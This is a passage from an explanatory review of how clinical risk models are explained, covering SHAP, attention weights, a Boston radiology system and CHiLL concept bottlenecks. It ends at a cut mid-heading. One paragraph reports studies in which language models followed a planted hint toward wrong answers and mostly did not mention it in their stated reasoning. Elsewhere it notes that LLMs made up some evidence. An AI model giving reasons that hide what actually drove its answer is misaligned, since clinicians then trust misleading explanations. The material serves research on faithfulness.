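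Both calculations are correct, but only the first shows what the model used. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that anyone who reports the scores should state them. A doctor who is shown "leg swelling: +10" also needs to know which version of the calculation produced it.

### Reasons a language model writes for itself

A language model can also write out its reasons, as the tuned gpt-oss-120b does before it gives a probability. Written reasons read much more naturally than a list of scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that their faithfulness is questionable, partly because language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs.

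*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In one question about a newborn, removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the cleft palate and small jaw did not. Across all questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

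This result is hard to interpret. A question may contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use them all and still give the same answer when one is removed. Bolla and colleagues also had the questions reworded without altering their content. Their figures imply that this changed the answer about 22% of the time, averaged over the six models, which is almost as often as removing a cited reason did.

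Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Blanking out one step of the stated reasoning at a time changed only about 10% of answers. Their other experiment is more convincing because they introduced the influence on the answer themselves, by adding a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. In clinical use, a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in an earlier note might act as such a hint.

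Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of written explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no predictions from short descriptions, including whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes. Other language models then guessed what each model would predict for a similar person, with and without seeing its explanation. The similar people came from real datasets and differed in at most two facts, which avoids the impossible patients that deleting facts creates.

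The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the wrong guesses. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside model lacks. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the answer wrong.

On average, written reasons therefore give some information about a model, but a doctor can't tell whether the reasons for a particular patient are misleading. None of these experiments used long patient records. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies this as the main gap in research on the faithfulness of medical reasoning.

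### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals and courts should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her main reason is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the black box computed, it would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the black box. When an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which cases are in the other 10%.

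Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while giving the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

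Explanations can also leave out too much. She shows an image classifier whose highlighted areas were nearly the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so the highlighting showed which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. A hospital that adds an explanation method also has to troubleshoot both the original model and the one that explains it.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

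The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. The 20 points that SHAP gives to leg swelling are its exact average contribution over orderings of the features. The score is incomplete, and a doctor may think it measures something else, but it isn't false. Rudin comes close to accepting this when she suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

### What imperfect explanations are good for

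Ribeiro and colleagues showed that explanations can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. It was only 57% accurate on a new set of websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 89% on the held-out posts and 69% on the websites. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse model, though testing on outside data would also have revealed the problem.

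A second experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 suspected it was relying on the snow. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. This fault was easy to see, however, and later research has found cases where explanations did not reveal that a model relied on a misleading pattern.

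Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, acknowledge that research but argue that explanations can be useful without replicating the model. Experts' accounts of their judgements often don't match how they reached those judgements either, and people rely on the accounts anyway. They cite a study in which highlighted X-rays made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, because the radiologists were better at overruling the model when it was wrong. They also cite studies in which explanations increased overreliance or made joint decisions worse, so the benefit depends on the setting.

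*Clinical deployment environments*, a paper on putting medical models into practice, recommends a narrower use of explanation methods, for troubleshooting and managing risk. It accepts that they can't establish whether a particular recommendation is correct. This is their most defensible use, because a developer who follows up a false lead loses an hour, and a real fault will usually show up in many patients' explanations. A doctor with one patient has neither safeguard, so Rudin's objection holds in that case. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, even the developer has little reason to prefer the black box.

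### Checks a clinical team can run

A team that already has a black box can start by explaining the same patients with two different methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and comparing the top five inputs. The overlap means little unless the team knows how many inputs there are, because two random lists of five share half an item on average if the record has 50 inputs, but two and a half if it has ten. Where the lists differ, the team should look for correlated findings and check how each method treats a missing value. Close agreement is encouraging, but both methods could still give wrong explanations because of the same unnatural records.

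The next check is to change the top-ranked input and rerun the model. If the model's output varies between runs, the team first needs to run the unchanged record several times to measure the variation. Replacing an ejection fraction of 25% with a normal 60% is better than deleting it because the record still describes a possible patient, although other findings may then need to change too. The team should change the top two inputs separately and then together. For the invented patient, changing either one would lower the risk to 20%, and changing both would lower it no further, which shows that the model predicts the higher risk only when both findings are present. If neither change had an effect alone but both together did, either finding would be enough to keep the predicted risk high.

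Comparing the method with random highlighting shows whether it is worth using. For each of 100 patients, the team deletes the five top-ranked inputs, restores them, deletes five random ones, and records which deletion changed the predicted risk more. With notes, the random words should also be medical terms, since doing better than words like "and" and "the" proves very little. If the method had no real information, deleting its top-ranked inputs would change the risk more for about 40 to 60 of the 100 patients. If the team's method does so for only 55, the team should not show its highlights to clinicians.

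## Weighting sentences by relevance: a radiology system from Boston

Unlike post-hoc methods, a relevance-weighting model scores the sentences as part of calculating the risk. This design comes from a system that McInerney, Dabiri and colleagues built with radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and described in *Query-Focused EHR Summarization to Aid Imaging Diagnosis* (2020). McInerney later led the 2024 paper that sorted risk models into four designs.

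Radiologists typically have less than ten minutes to interpret and report on a case, and one scan can contain thousands of images, so they have almost no time to read the patient's notes. With the Boston system, a radiologist enters a suspected diagnosis and gets a list of relevant sentences from earlier notes. The system also calculates the probability that the patient will later receive that diagnosis, but its designers' goal was to produce the list.

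### From sentences to a risk

The system splits the notes into sentences and uses ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical notes, to convert each sentence separately into an embedding of 64 numbers. It converts the name of the suspected diagnosis into another 64 numbers in the same way. To score a sentence, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. If sᵢ is the embedding of sentence i and q is the embedding of the diagnosis, the score is sᵢ·q and the relevance weight is

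aᵢ = exp(sᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ·q)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. Suppose the invented patient's three sentences score 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for pulmonary edema. Their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The system then averages the sentence embeddings using these weights and classifies the average:

P = σ( U₂ ReLU( U₁[Σ aᵢsᵢ, q] + b₁ ) + b₂ )

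The square brackets mean joining the average and the diagnosis embedding into one list of 128 numbers. Training sets the values of U₁, U₂, b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ converts log odds into a probability.

### Training on later diagnosis codes

Having doctors mark the relevant sentences for every diagnosis would cost far too much, so McInerney and colleagues trained the system using the diagnosis codes already in patients' records. For each code that appeared at least twice in a record, which suggests a lasting condition, they found a radiology report from the year before the code first appeared. They gave the model only the notes from before that point and trained it to predict which codes would come later.

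The model is trained without labels showing which sentences are relevant. It learns the weights only because good weights improve the prediction. If one sentence in a patient's notes mentions new headaches, another mentions blurry vision, and a brain tumour code appears later, the model predicts better when those two sentences carry most of the weight in the average.

The codes were a rough guide to what patients had. When radiologists read the later reports and listed the diagnoses, they confirmed only 107 of the 338 taken from the codes and added 105 that the codes had missed. The predictions were also weak, with an AUROC of 0.683 for later codes in the version of the model that was best at finding sentences. McInerney and colleagues were not interested in the predictions for their own sake, but a hospital using this design as a risk model would have to care about their accuracy.

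### How well it found relevant sentences

Two radiologists marked 1,840 sentences in the notes of 35 patients as relevant to particular diagnoses. The trained system ranked marked sentences above unmarked ones with an AUROC of 0.842. Word matching, which compares the words in a sentence with those in the diagnosis's description, had an AUROC of 0.578. Versions trained on MIMIC-III scored up to 0.783 on the Boston notes, so the method carries over to another hospital fairly well.

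In a test on seven other patients, radiologists judged the top 20 sentences from each method, and the two methods performed almost equally. Precision was 0.186 for the trained system and 0.173 for word matching, or about 3.7 and 3.5 relevant sentences in a list of 20.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Word matching gave a score of zero to about 80% of the marked sentences because they shared no words with the diagnosis, which greatly lowers its AUROC. But a radiologist reads only the top of the list, where word matching can place sentences that name the diagnosis. Those sentences often recorded a diagnosis the patient already had or one that doctors were considering. The trained system is better at finding less obvious evidence. On the first set of patients, its top-20 precision was also clearly better, at 0.144 against 0.085. Seven patients are too few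 to settle which result is more typical.

The radiologists also disagreed about which sentences were relevant. On four records that both marked, they agreed on 40 sentences for the diagnoses they had in common, but one marked 110 more and the other 13 more.

All of these tests measured relevance. McInerney and colleagues did not delete the top-ranked sentences and recalculate the risk, or otherwise test whether those sentences drove the prediction. The results therefore show that the weights are fairly plausible, but not that they faithfully explain the prediction.

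### A large weight can have a small effect

Suppose each of the invented patient's sentences has one value instead of 64 numbers, and positive values point towards pulmonary edema. The weighted average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.4. Deleting a sentence means removing it and rescaling the other weights so that they sum to one again.

| Sentence | Weight | Value | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
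| Ejection fraction 25% | 0.6 | +2 | 0.50 |
| New leg swelling | 0.3 | +1 | 1.57 |
| Lungs clear on X-ray | 0.1 | −1 | 1.67 |

The X-ray has a third of the leg swelling's weight, but deleting it changes the average more (by 0.27 against 0.17). In general, deleting sentence i changes the average by

aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) × (m − vᵢ)

where m is the average and vᵢ is the sentence's value. The effect depends on the weight and on how far the sentence's value is from the average. A sentence whose value equals the average has no effect at all, however large its weight.

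The weights also don't show whether a sentence counts for or against the diagnosis. If the values were −2, −1 and +1, the average would be −1.4 and the prediction would reverse, but the display would look the same. The weights are computed from the sentences and the queried diagnosis before the classifier runs, so they don't depend on its answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, makes a similar point about plain attention maps, which are not tied to a particular output.

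The leg swelling points towards pulmonary edema, yet deleting it raises the average, because its value of +1 is below 1.4. If earlier notes repeat the leg swelling so that it appears three times, each copy gets its own weight and the average falls to 1.25, although the copies add no new information about the patient. Software for this design should therefore remove copied text first.

The real system doesn't have even these values, because each sentence contributes 64 numbers to the average and the ReLU step makes the effect of one sentence depend on the others. For example, a finding might change the risk only when another finding has pushed one of the intermediate numbers above zero. The only way to learn how "new leg swelling" affects this patient's risk is therefore to run the model without it.

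### How RETAIN shows direction

An earlier model avoided some of these problems. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the diagnosis, drug and procedure codes that patients accumulated over their visits. They noted that a weight for a visit shows which visit was influential but not why. RETAIN therefore gives each visit a positive weight α and also a list of multipliers β, which can be positive or negative. Its last step is linear, so the contribution of each code to the log odds is

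contribution = α × W(β ⊙ e) × x

Here e is the code's embedding, ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number, W converts the result to log odds, and x is 1 if the code is present. The contributions and a constant add up exactly to the predicted log odds. With a linear last step, the Boston system could split its prediction into sentence contributions in the same way. In the simplified example, these would be +1.2 for the ejection fraction, +0.3 for the swelling and −0.1 for the X-ray.

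RETAIN's readable last step barely reduced its accuracy. On records from Sutter Health, a large American health system, its AUROC was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of codes.

Choi and colleagues gave the example of a patient who had skin problems for some time and then heart problems. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. When they added two drugs for an irregular heartbeat to the record, the drugs had negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. But the contributions of valve disease and the irregular heartbeat from the last visit also fell, because recurrent networks compute α and β from the whole history. A contribution in RETAIN is therefore an exact part of the sum for the current record, but it doesn't show what the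 risk would be if the code were absent.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Relevance weights are a form of attention, and researchers had been arguing about whether attention explains predictions since the year before the Boston system appeared. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that it largely does not. Wallace also worked on the Boston system.

The researchers trained recurrent networks on a range of texts, including MIMIC-III discharge summaries, which the networks used to recognise diabetes and to tell acute from chronic anaemia. If attention is a faithful explanation, deleting the words with the largest weights should change the prediction most. On the medical tasks, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.4. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the prediction.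 The researchers could also often find very different weights that changed the predicted probability by no more than one percentage point, so a display of those weights would have highlighted other words as the reason for almost the same prediction.

Patients whom the model judged to have diabetes were a notable exception, because shuffling the weights changed their predictions a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis, so the prediction drops sharply when those words get little weight.

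Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with substitute weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, produces behavior that no trained model would show. They also argued that attention gives one possible explanation, and that finding another doesn't make it false.

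Their own experiments gave mixed results. They trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while weighting the words as differently as possible. The second network did this on both medical tasks without losing accuracy, though its weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's substitutes had. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that looked at words without their context. For diabetes, this model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 the best) of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the second network's and 0.40 with equal weights. For anaemia, it scored 0.93 with both the original weights and the second network's.

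The diabetes result shows that trained weights can carry information about which words matter, which supports using them to search a record, as the Boston system does. But it doesn't show that they explain a particular patient's risk, since two networks can predict the same risk and highlight different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention, and add that human judges should decide whether highlights are plausible. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts sorted 1,000 research articles by study type. They rated attention highlights no higher than about 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the model's predicted probability above 4.

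The Boston system's weights may explain its predictions better than those of the recurrent networks in this dispute. In a recurrent network, the embedding of each word also contains information from the words around it, so a weight on "swelling" may reflect something elsewhere in the note. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement between weights and gradients, about 0.7 to 0.8 on the medical tasks, in simple networks that embed each word separately. The Boston system similarly embeds each sentence separately, but it lacks the simple networks' linear last step, so their results may not carry over.

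### Tests that delete the top-weighted inputs

The most direct evidence on sentence weights comes from *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019). They set the largest weight in a document to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the model's chosen category changed. They then did the same with a random weight. The documents were reviews and online questions, averaging 4 to 16 sentences each.

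In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the category. When only one deletion changed it, that was usually the deletion of the top-weighted sentence. The weights were better than chance, but the "most important" sentence was rarely decisive, probably because several sentences supported the same category. Serrano and Smith also tried deleting sentences or words in order until the category changed. Ranking them by the gradient for each weight often required fewer deletions than ranking them by the weights alone. Gradient-weighted attention, which did best in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, combines the weights with their gradients.

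A recent test on hospital measurements was more favourable. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a model that predicts a patient's next measurements from recent ones, such as heart rate and blood results. Removing the three variables with the largest weights raised the average squared error from about 0.002 to 0.044, while removing the three with the smallest weights left it almost unchanged.

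The large increase is good evidence that the top three variables mattered together. The comparison with the bottom three is less informative, because removing inputs with weights close to zero barely changes a weighted average. Removing three randomly chosen variables would have been a stricter comparison. The model also predicts measurements rather than a diagnosis. In one example, 84% of the weight for predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was on the patient's previous creatinine.

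Results can also depend on how researchers delete an input. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the ranking of explanation methods changed with what replaced the deleted parts of the image. Masking the attention instead left the image intact and separated the methods more clearly. This is encouraging for relevance weighting, because a sentence's weight is easy to set to zero.

### Later systems

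Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebra*, describe a system that estimates the risk of dementia from notes, structured records and scans. One component weights the sentences in the notes and shows the clinician those with the highest weights. The weights show how relevant a sentence is but not whether it points toward or away from dementia, so a language model then labels each sentence as positive, neutral or negative for dementia.

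The labels make the display easier to read, but they are added post hoc. They show how a language model interprets each sentence, and the classifier may have used that sentence in the opposite direction. A sentence such as "family worried about memory, tests normal" could easily get a label that doesn't match its effect on the predicted risk.

Cerebra predicted dementia within three years with an AUROC of 0.80 at one hospital, compared with 0.74 for the best model using a single type of data. Doctors who used it were 17.5 percentage points more accurate at estimating future risk. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show whether the sentence weights or their labels helped.

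Several of the Boston researchers later used language models instead of weighted sentences. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023), the models wrote short summaries of the evidence for a suspected diagnosis. On notes from the same hospital, radiologists judged 59% of the evidence from one model and 48% from another to be useful, compared with 40% of the sentences from a simple ranking method. The ranking method used untrained similarity scores, so the study doesn't show how the 2020 system would have compared. On average, 5% and 9% of the language models' evidence was made up, including some plausible risk factors, whereas a system that copies sentences from the notes can't make up evidence.

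### Checks a clinician can run

The simplest check is to read each top-weighted sentence in the original note, which may show that it is years old, describes a relative or comes from a list of conditions to rule out. The Boston system also embeds each sentence separately. If a note reads "Leg swelling noted in May. This has now resolved," the model cannot connect the two sentences, and a clinician who reads only the first because it is highlighted would also miss that the swelling has resolved.

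To find out whether a sentence affected the predicted risk, the clinician or a technical colleague can delete it and run the model again. In the Boston design, this isolates the sentence's effect, because the other embeddings stay the same and the other weights keep their proportions. They need to delete every copy of the sentence, or the remaining copies will take over most of its weight. They should also delete sentences that report the same finding in different words. Separately deleting a lower-weighted sentence gives a useful comparison, since the invented patient's lowest-weighted sentence had more effect than the middle one.

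If the risk falls, the sentence was raising it compared with the rest of the notes. If the risk rises, the sentence may have been evidence against the diagnosis, like the clear X-ray, or only weaker evidence for it than the other sentences, like the leg swelling. The clinician has to read the sentence to tell which.

Clinicians can also check the system by querying a diagnosis that the patient clearly doesn't have, such as a broken hip. The weights always sum to one, so the system will still rank some sentences highest. But the predicted risk should be low, and the top sentences should differ from those for pulmonary edema. If the same sentences rank highest for both diagnoses, the weights probably reflect something general about those sentences rather than their relevance to the diagnosis.

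Ahsan and colleagues ran a similar check on their language models, using 40 notes from patients without the queried condition. When a single prompt asked for both an answer and the evidence, one model correctly answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes and the other for 28%. When they asked for the answer first, and for evidence only after a "yes", both models answered "no" every time. A relevance-weighting system could likewise show its sentences only when the predicted risk is above a set threshold, provided the predictions are accurate enough to rely on.

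## Logistic regression on features a language model infers: CHiLL

A coefficient in a logistic regression shows whether an input raises or lowers the predicted risk, which a sentence's relevance weight doesn't. But the regression needs inputs that a person can name, and somebody usually has to extract them from the notes by hand. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), short for "crafting high-level latents", was the first paper to describe in full a design that gives this extraction to a language model. A clinician writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", the language model answers them, and a logistic regression weights the answers.

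The language model was Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google. It runs on a single graphics card, so a hospital can use it without sending patients' notes to an outside company.

### From a question to a number

The researchers gave the model a note followed by a question and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The inferred feature for question n is

fₙ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

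If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.57, "no" 0.03 and other words the rest, the feature is 0.57/0.60, or 0.95. A simpler version records 1 if "yes" is the likeliest next word and 0 if it isn't. The regression then computes

p = σ(b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …)

where σ converts log odds into a probability. Training sets only the intercept b₀ and the coefficients. Flan-T5 itself stays unchanged and gets no information about which patients had the outcome.

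Flan-T5 can read only a short text at a time, so the researchers split each patient's notes into chunks of up to 512 tokens and used at most four chunks. They asked every question about every chunk and kept the highest value for each question. If the four values for "leg swelling" are 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.20, the feature is 0.90. Taking the highest value makes sense for a finding that only one note mentions.

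The maximum also has drawbacks. It ignores time, so "lungs clear" in an old note can outweigh fluid on today's X-ray. It also makes a wrong "yes" more likely as the number of chunks grows. If each chunk had an independent 5% chance of a wrong "yes", 19% of patients with four chunks would get at least one, as would 64% of patients with twenty.

### The invented patient's sum

Suppose a hospital has trained such a model for pulmonary edema with three questions, and the fitted intercept is −1.5. The intercept is the log odds for a patient whose answers are all "no" with certainty, so that patient's risk is 18%.

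| Question | Answer | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have heart failure? | 0.95 | +1.2 | +1.14 |
| Does the patient have new leg swelling? | 0.90 | +0.8 | +0.72 |
| Are the patient's lungs clear? | 0.80 | −1.5 | −1.20 |

The total is −1.5 + 1.14 + 0.72 − 1.20 = −0.84, which corresponds to a risk of 30%. The clinician can redo this sum, see that the clear lungs lowered the risk, and compare each answer with the notes.

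If the language model misreads the X-ray sentence and gives "clear lungs" a value of 0.1, that feature's contribution shrinks to −0.15, which brings the total to 0.21 and the risk to 55%. The display still faithfully shows the numbers the model added up, but one of them is false. McInerney and colleagues warn in CHiLL that an explanation can make clinical sense even when the language model's answers behind it are wrong. A clinician who has seen the X-ray report would quickly spot the 0.1, but one who hasn't might accept the 55%.

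### Accuracy on four tasks

The researchers tested CHiLL on four tasks. Three used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital (from the first 48 hours of notes), and which diagnoses from a list a patient had. For these three, the researchers asked the language model about the ten most common diagnosis codes, whether the patient has a chronic illness, and whether the condition is life-threatening.

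The fourth task was to assign 12 labels, such as edema or fracture, to written chest X-ray reports. The researchers acknowledge that this task has no practical use of its own, because the labels came from CheXpert, a program that labels reports automatically. They used it to test questions written by an expert, a radiologist on the team who wrote 105 of them.

| AUROC | Diagnoses | Readmission | Death | X-ray reports |
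|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Regression on 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Regression on 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| CHiLL, probabilities | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| CHiLL, yes/no answers | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

CHiLL scored lower than both ClinicalBERT and the 30,000-word regression on every task, by 0.035 to 0.111. Part of ClinicalBERT's lead on the X-ray reports comes from the labels, which the reports often state explicitly. The 30,000-word regression has too many coefficients for anyone to read. CHiLL scored slightly higher on all four tasks than a regression on only 100 words, which a person could read.

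Replacing the probabilities with yes/no answers lowered the AUROC by 0.023 for readmission and by up to 0.088 for death. The most likely reason is that a mistaken probability changes the predicted risk less than a mistaken yes/no answer does. If the invented patient's answers were all rounded to 1, her risk would be 27%, and a wrong "no" for clear lungs would raise it to 62%, a bigger jump than the one from 30% to 55% with probabilities.

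Later results with stronger language models are mixed on how much accuracy the design loses. Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, predicted whether prostate cancer would return in 147 patients. The AUROC was 0.771 with features that clinicians had extracted by hand over a year, 0.732 with features that a language model extracted under clinicians' guidance, and 0.761 with features from a fully automated search. But the cancer returned in only 11 patients, far too few to rank the three methods.

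### Do the coefficients make sense?

Before training, the radiologist had marked which questions should support which labels. McInerney and colleagues then ranked the 105 questions by coefficient for each label and used AUROC to measure how well the marked questions ranked above the unmarked ones. The AUROC averaged 0.67 over the 12 labels. The coefficients therefore partly matched the radiologist's expectations, although the regression was fitted without using the markings or the meaning of the questions.

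For lung opacity the figure was 0.29, worse than chance. The radiologist had listed only two questions under that label, about blood and fluid in the air sacs. Questions about hazy or lobar opacities, which are clearly relevant too, were listed under pneumonia and other labels, so the measure penalised the model for ranking them highly. Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it) scored a perfect 1.00. Its one marked question nearly repeats the label: "Does this patient have an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette?"

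Individual coefficients are more informative than these averages. For example, the radiologist was surprised that the model for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, had a negative coefficient for "apical lucency", an unusually dark area at the top of a lung. Apical lucency suggests a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and lets it partly collapse, so a "yes" ought to raise the probability of atelectasis.

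The researchers suspect that the cause is how radiologists write reports. A pneumothorax can be an emergency, and a radiologist who finds one often doesn't look for the less important atelectasis, or doesn't mention it. Reports with signs of pneumothorax would then mention atelectasis less often, even though atelectasis is more common in these patients. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the training data, which record what radiologists wrote. A hospital that used the model to find patients with atelectasis would miss some of those who also have a pneumothorax, and a clinician can see this problem from the coefficient before the model scores anyone.

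In a second inspection, the radiologist examined one report that counted as a false positive because the model predicted edema and CheXpert's label was "no edema". The researchers picked it because edema looked likely at first glance. The radiologist went through the answers with the largest contributions to find the mistake. The top two, "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", both mean that something has filled the lung's air sacs. Both described the report accurately and can support edema, though they more often indicate pneumonia or another cause. On rereading the report, the radiologist concluded that the patient did have edema and that CheXpert was wrong.

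With ClinicalBERT, the radiologist could also have reread the report, but would have had no list of findings to compare with it. Reference labels are also wrong often enough to matter. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) found that about 7.5% of the routinely recorded values used to grade a language model were wrong.

In a third case, the model correctly predicted pneumonia although the coefficient for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, a typical sign of pneumonia) was negative. Flan-T5 had correctly found the consolidation, so the error was in the regression. This can happen when questions overlap. If "consolidation" and "lobar opacity" nearly always have the same answer, coefficients of −1 and +3 predict about as well as +1 and +1, because only their sum matters. Each coefficient shows the effect of changing one answer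 while all the others stay fixed, but there may be very few patients for whom only that answer differs.

### Concept bottleneck models and corrected answers

CHiLL belongs to a family of models that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named. These models first predict concepts people have chosen, then predict the outcome from those concepts alone. The paper's medical example graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, as the typical error was 0.418 of a grade, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. The networks learned the concepts from X-rays that radiologists had labelled. CHiLL needs no such labels, because a general language model can already interpret medical terms to some extent.

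A bottleneck's main attraction is that a user can correct a concept and see the prediction change. If the invented patient's "clear lungs" value were 0.1, her clinician could change it to 1, since the report plainly describes clear lungs, and the risk would be 24%. This is lower than the original 30% because that figure used the language model's own answer of 0.8. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes the model's input, not the patient. Setting "leg swelling" to zero doesn't predict what would happen if a drug reduced the swelling.

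*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of editing the inputs to a model that diagnoses acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. The model combined measurements with yes/no answers about the patient's notes from Llama 3, Meta's open language model. For one patient, Llama wrongly reported a cardiac arrest, which made the model miss the ARDS. Correcting that answer fixed the diagnosis.

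Their overall results are less convincing. They edited only patients whom the model had already misclassified, and a clinician wouldn't know which patients those were. Replacing three concepts at once with their true values corrected 18 of 22 missed cases, but replacing them with the average across all patients corrected 17. The true values had a much larger advantage on false alarms, where they corrected 45 of 55 and the average corrected 10.

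### Does the feature mean what its question says?

CHiLL doesn't show the clinician how the language model reached an answer, and a 0.95 for heart failure comes with no sentence to support it. A "no" is ambiguous because CHiLL has no option for "not stated". Less obviously, a score may also reflect information unrelated to the question.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to estimate the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. They then used these two numbers to predict whether digits were odd or even, in a set with no 4s or 5s. Knowing that a digit was neither a 4 nor a 5 should not have helped, because that was true of every digit in the set, yet the predictions were 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Small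 differences between the low probabilities reflected the shape of each digit.

The same could happen with notes. Flan-T5 might give "diabetes" a value of 0.05 for a short, cheerful note and 0.20 for a long, grim one, though neither patient has diabetes. The regression would use the difference to predict death, and its positive coefficient for diabetes would partly reflect how grim the note is. Researchers call this concept leakage, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines as information about the outcome that passes through the concepts but is absent from the correct concept labels. This is a different problem from input that reveals future events.

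CHiLL's results contain a hint of concept leakage. For predicting death, a regression on the patients' actual diagnosis codes had an AUROC of 0.697. A regression on Flan-T5's yes/no answers about the same ten codes did about as well, at 0.699, but one on its probabilities scored 0.752, even though those probabilities were only estimates of the codes. Leakage would explain the higher score, but so would errors in the codes, which are notoriously unreliable. The confidence intervals also overlap slightly.

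It is unclear whether yes/no answers prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that concepts cannot leak if a model learns them separately from the outcome and converts them to yes or no. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about the data than expected. A language model's mistakes can also leak information. If it wrongly answers "yes" to heart failure mostly for very sick patients, the answer still conveys how sick the patient is.

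*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can carry unrelated information, which is hard to detect because it doesn't hurt the predictions. McInerney and colleagues found a possible case among their readmission coefficients. Narrowed heart arteries ranked near the top when Flan-T5 supplied the answers but not when the regression used the real codes. They attribute the difference to faulty answers from Flan-T5.

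### How accurate the answers are

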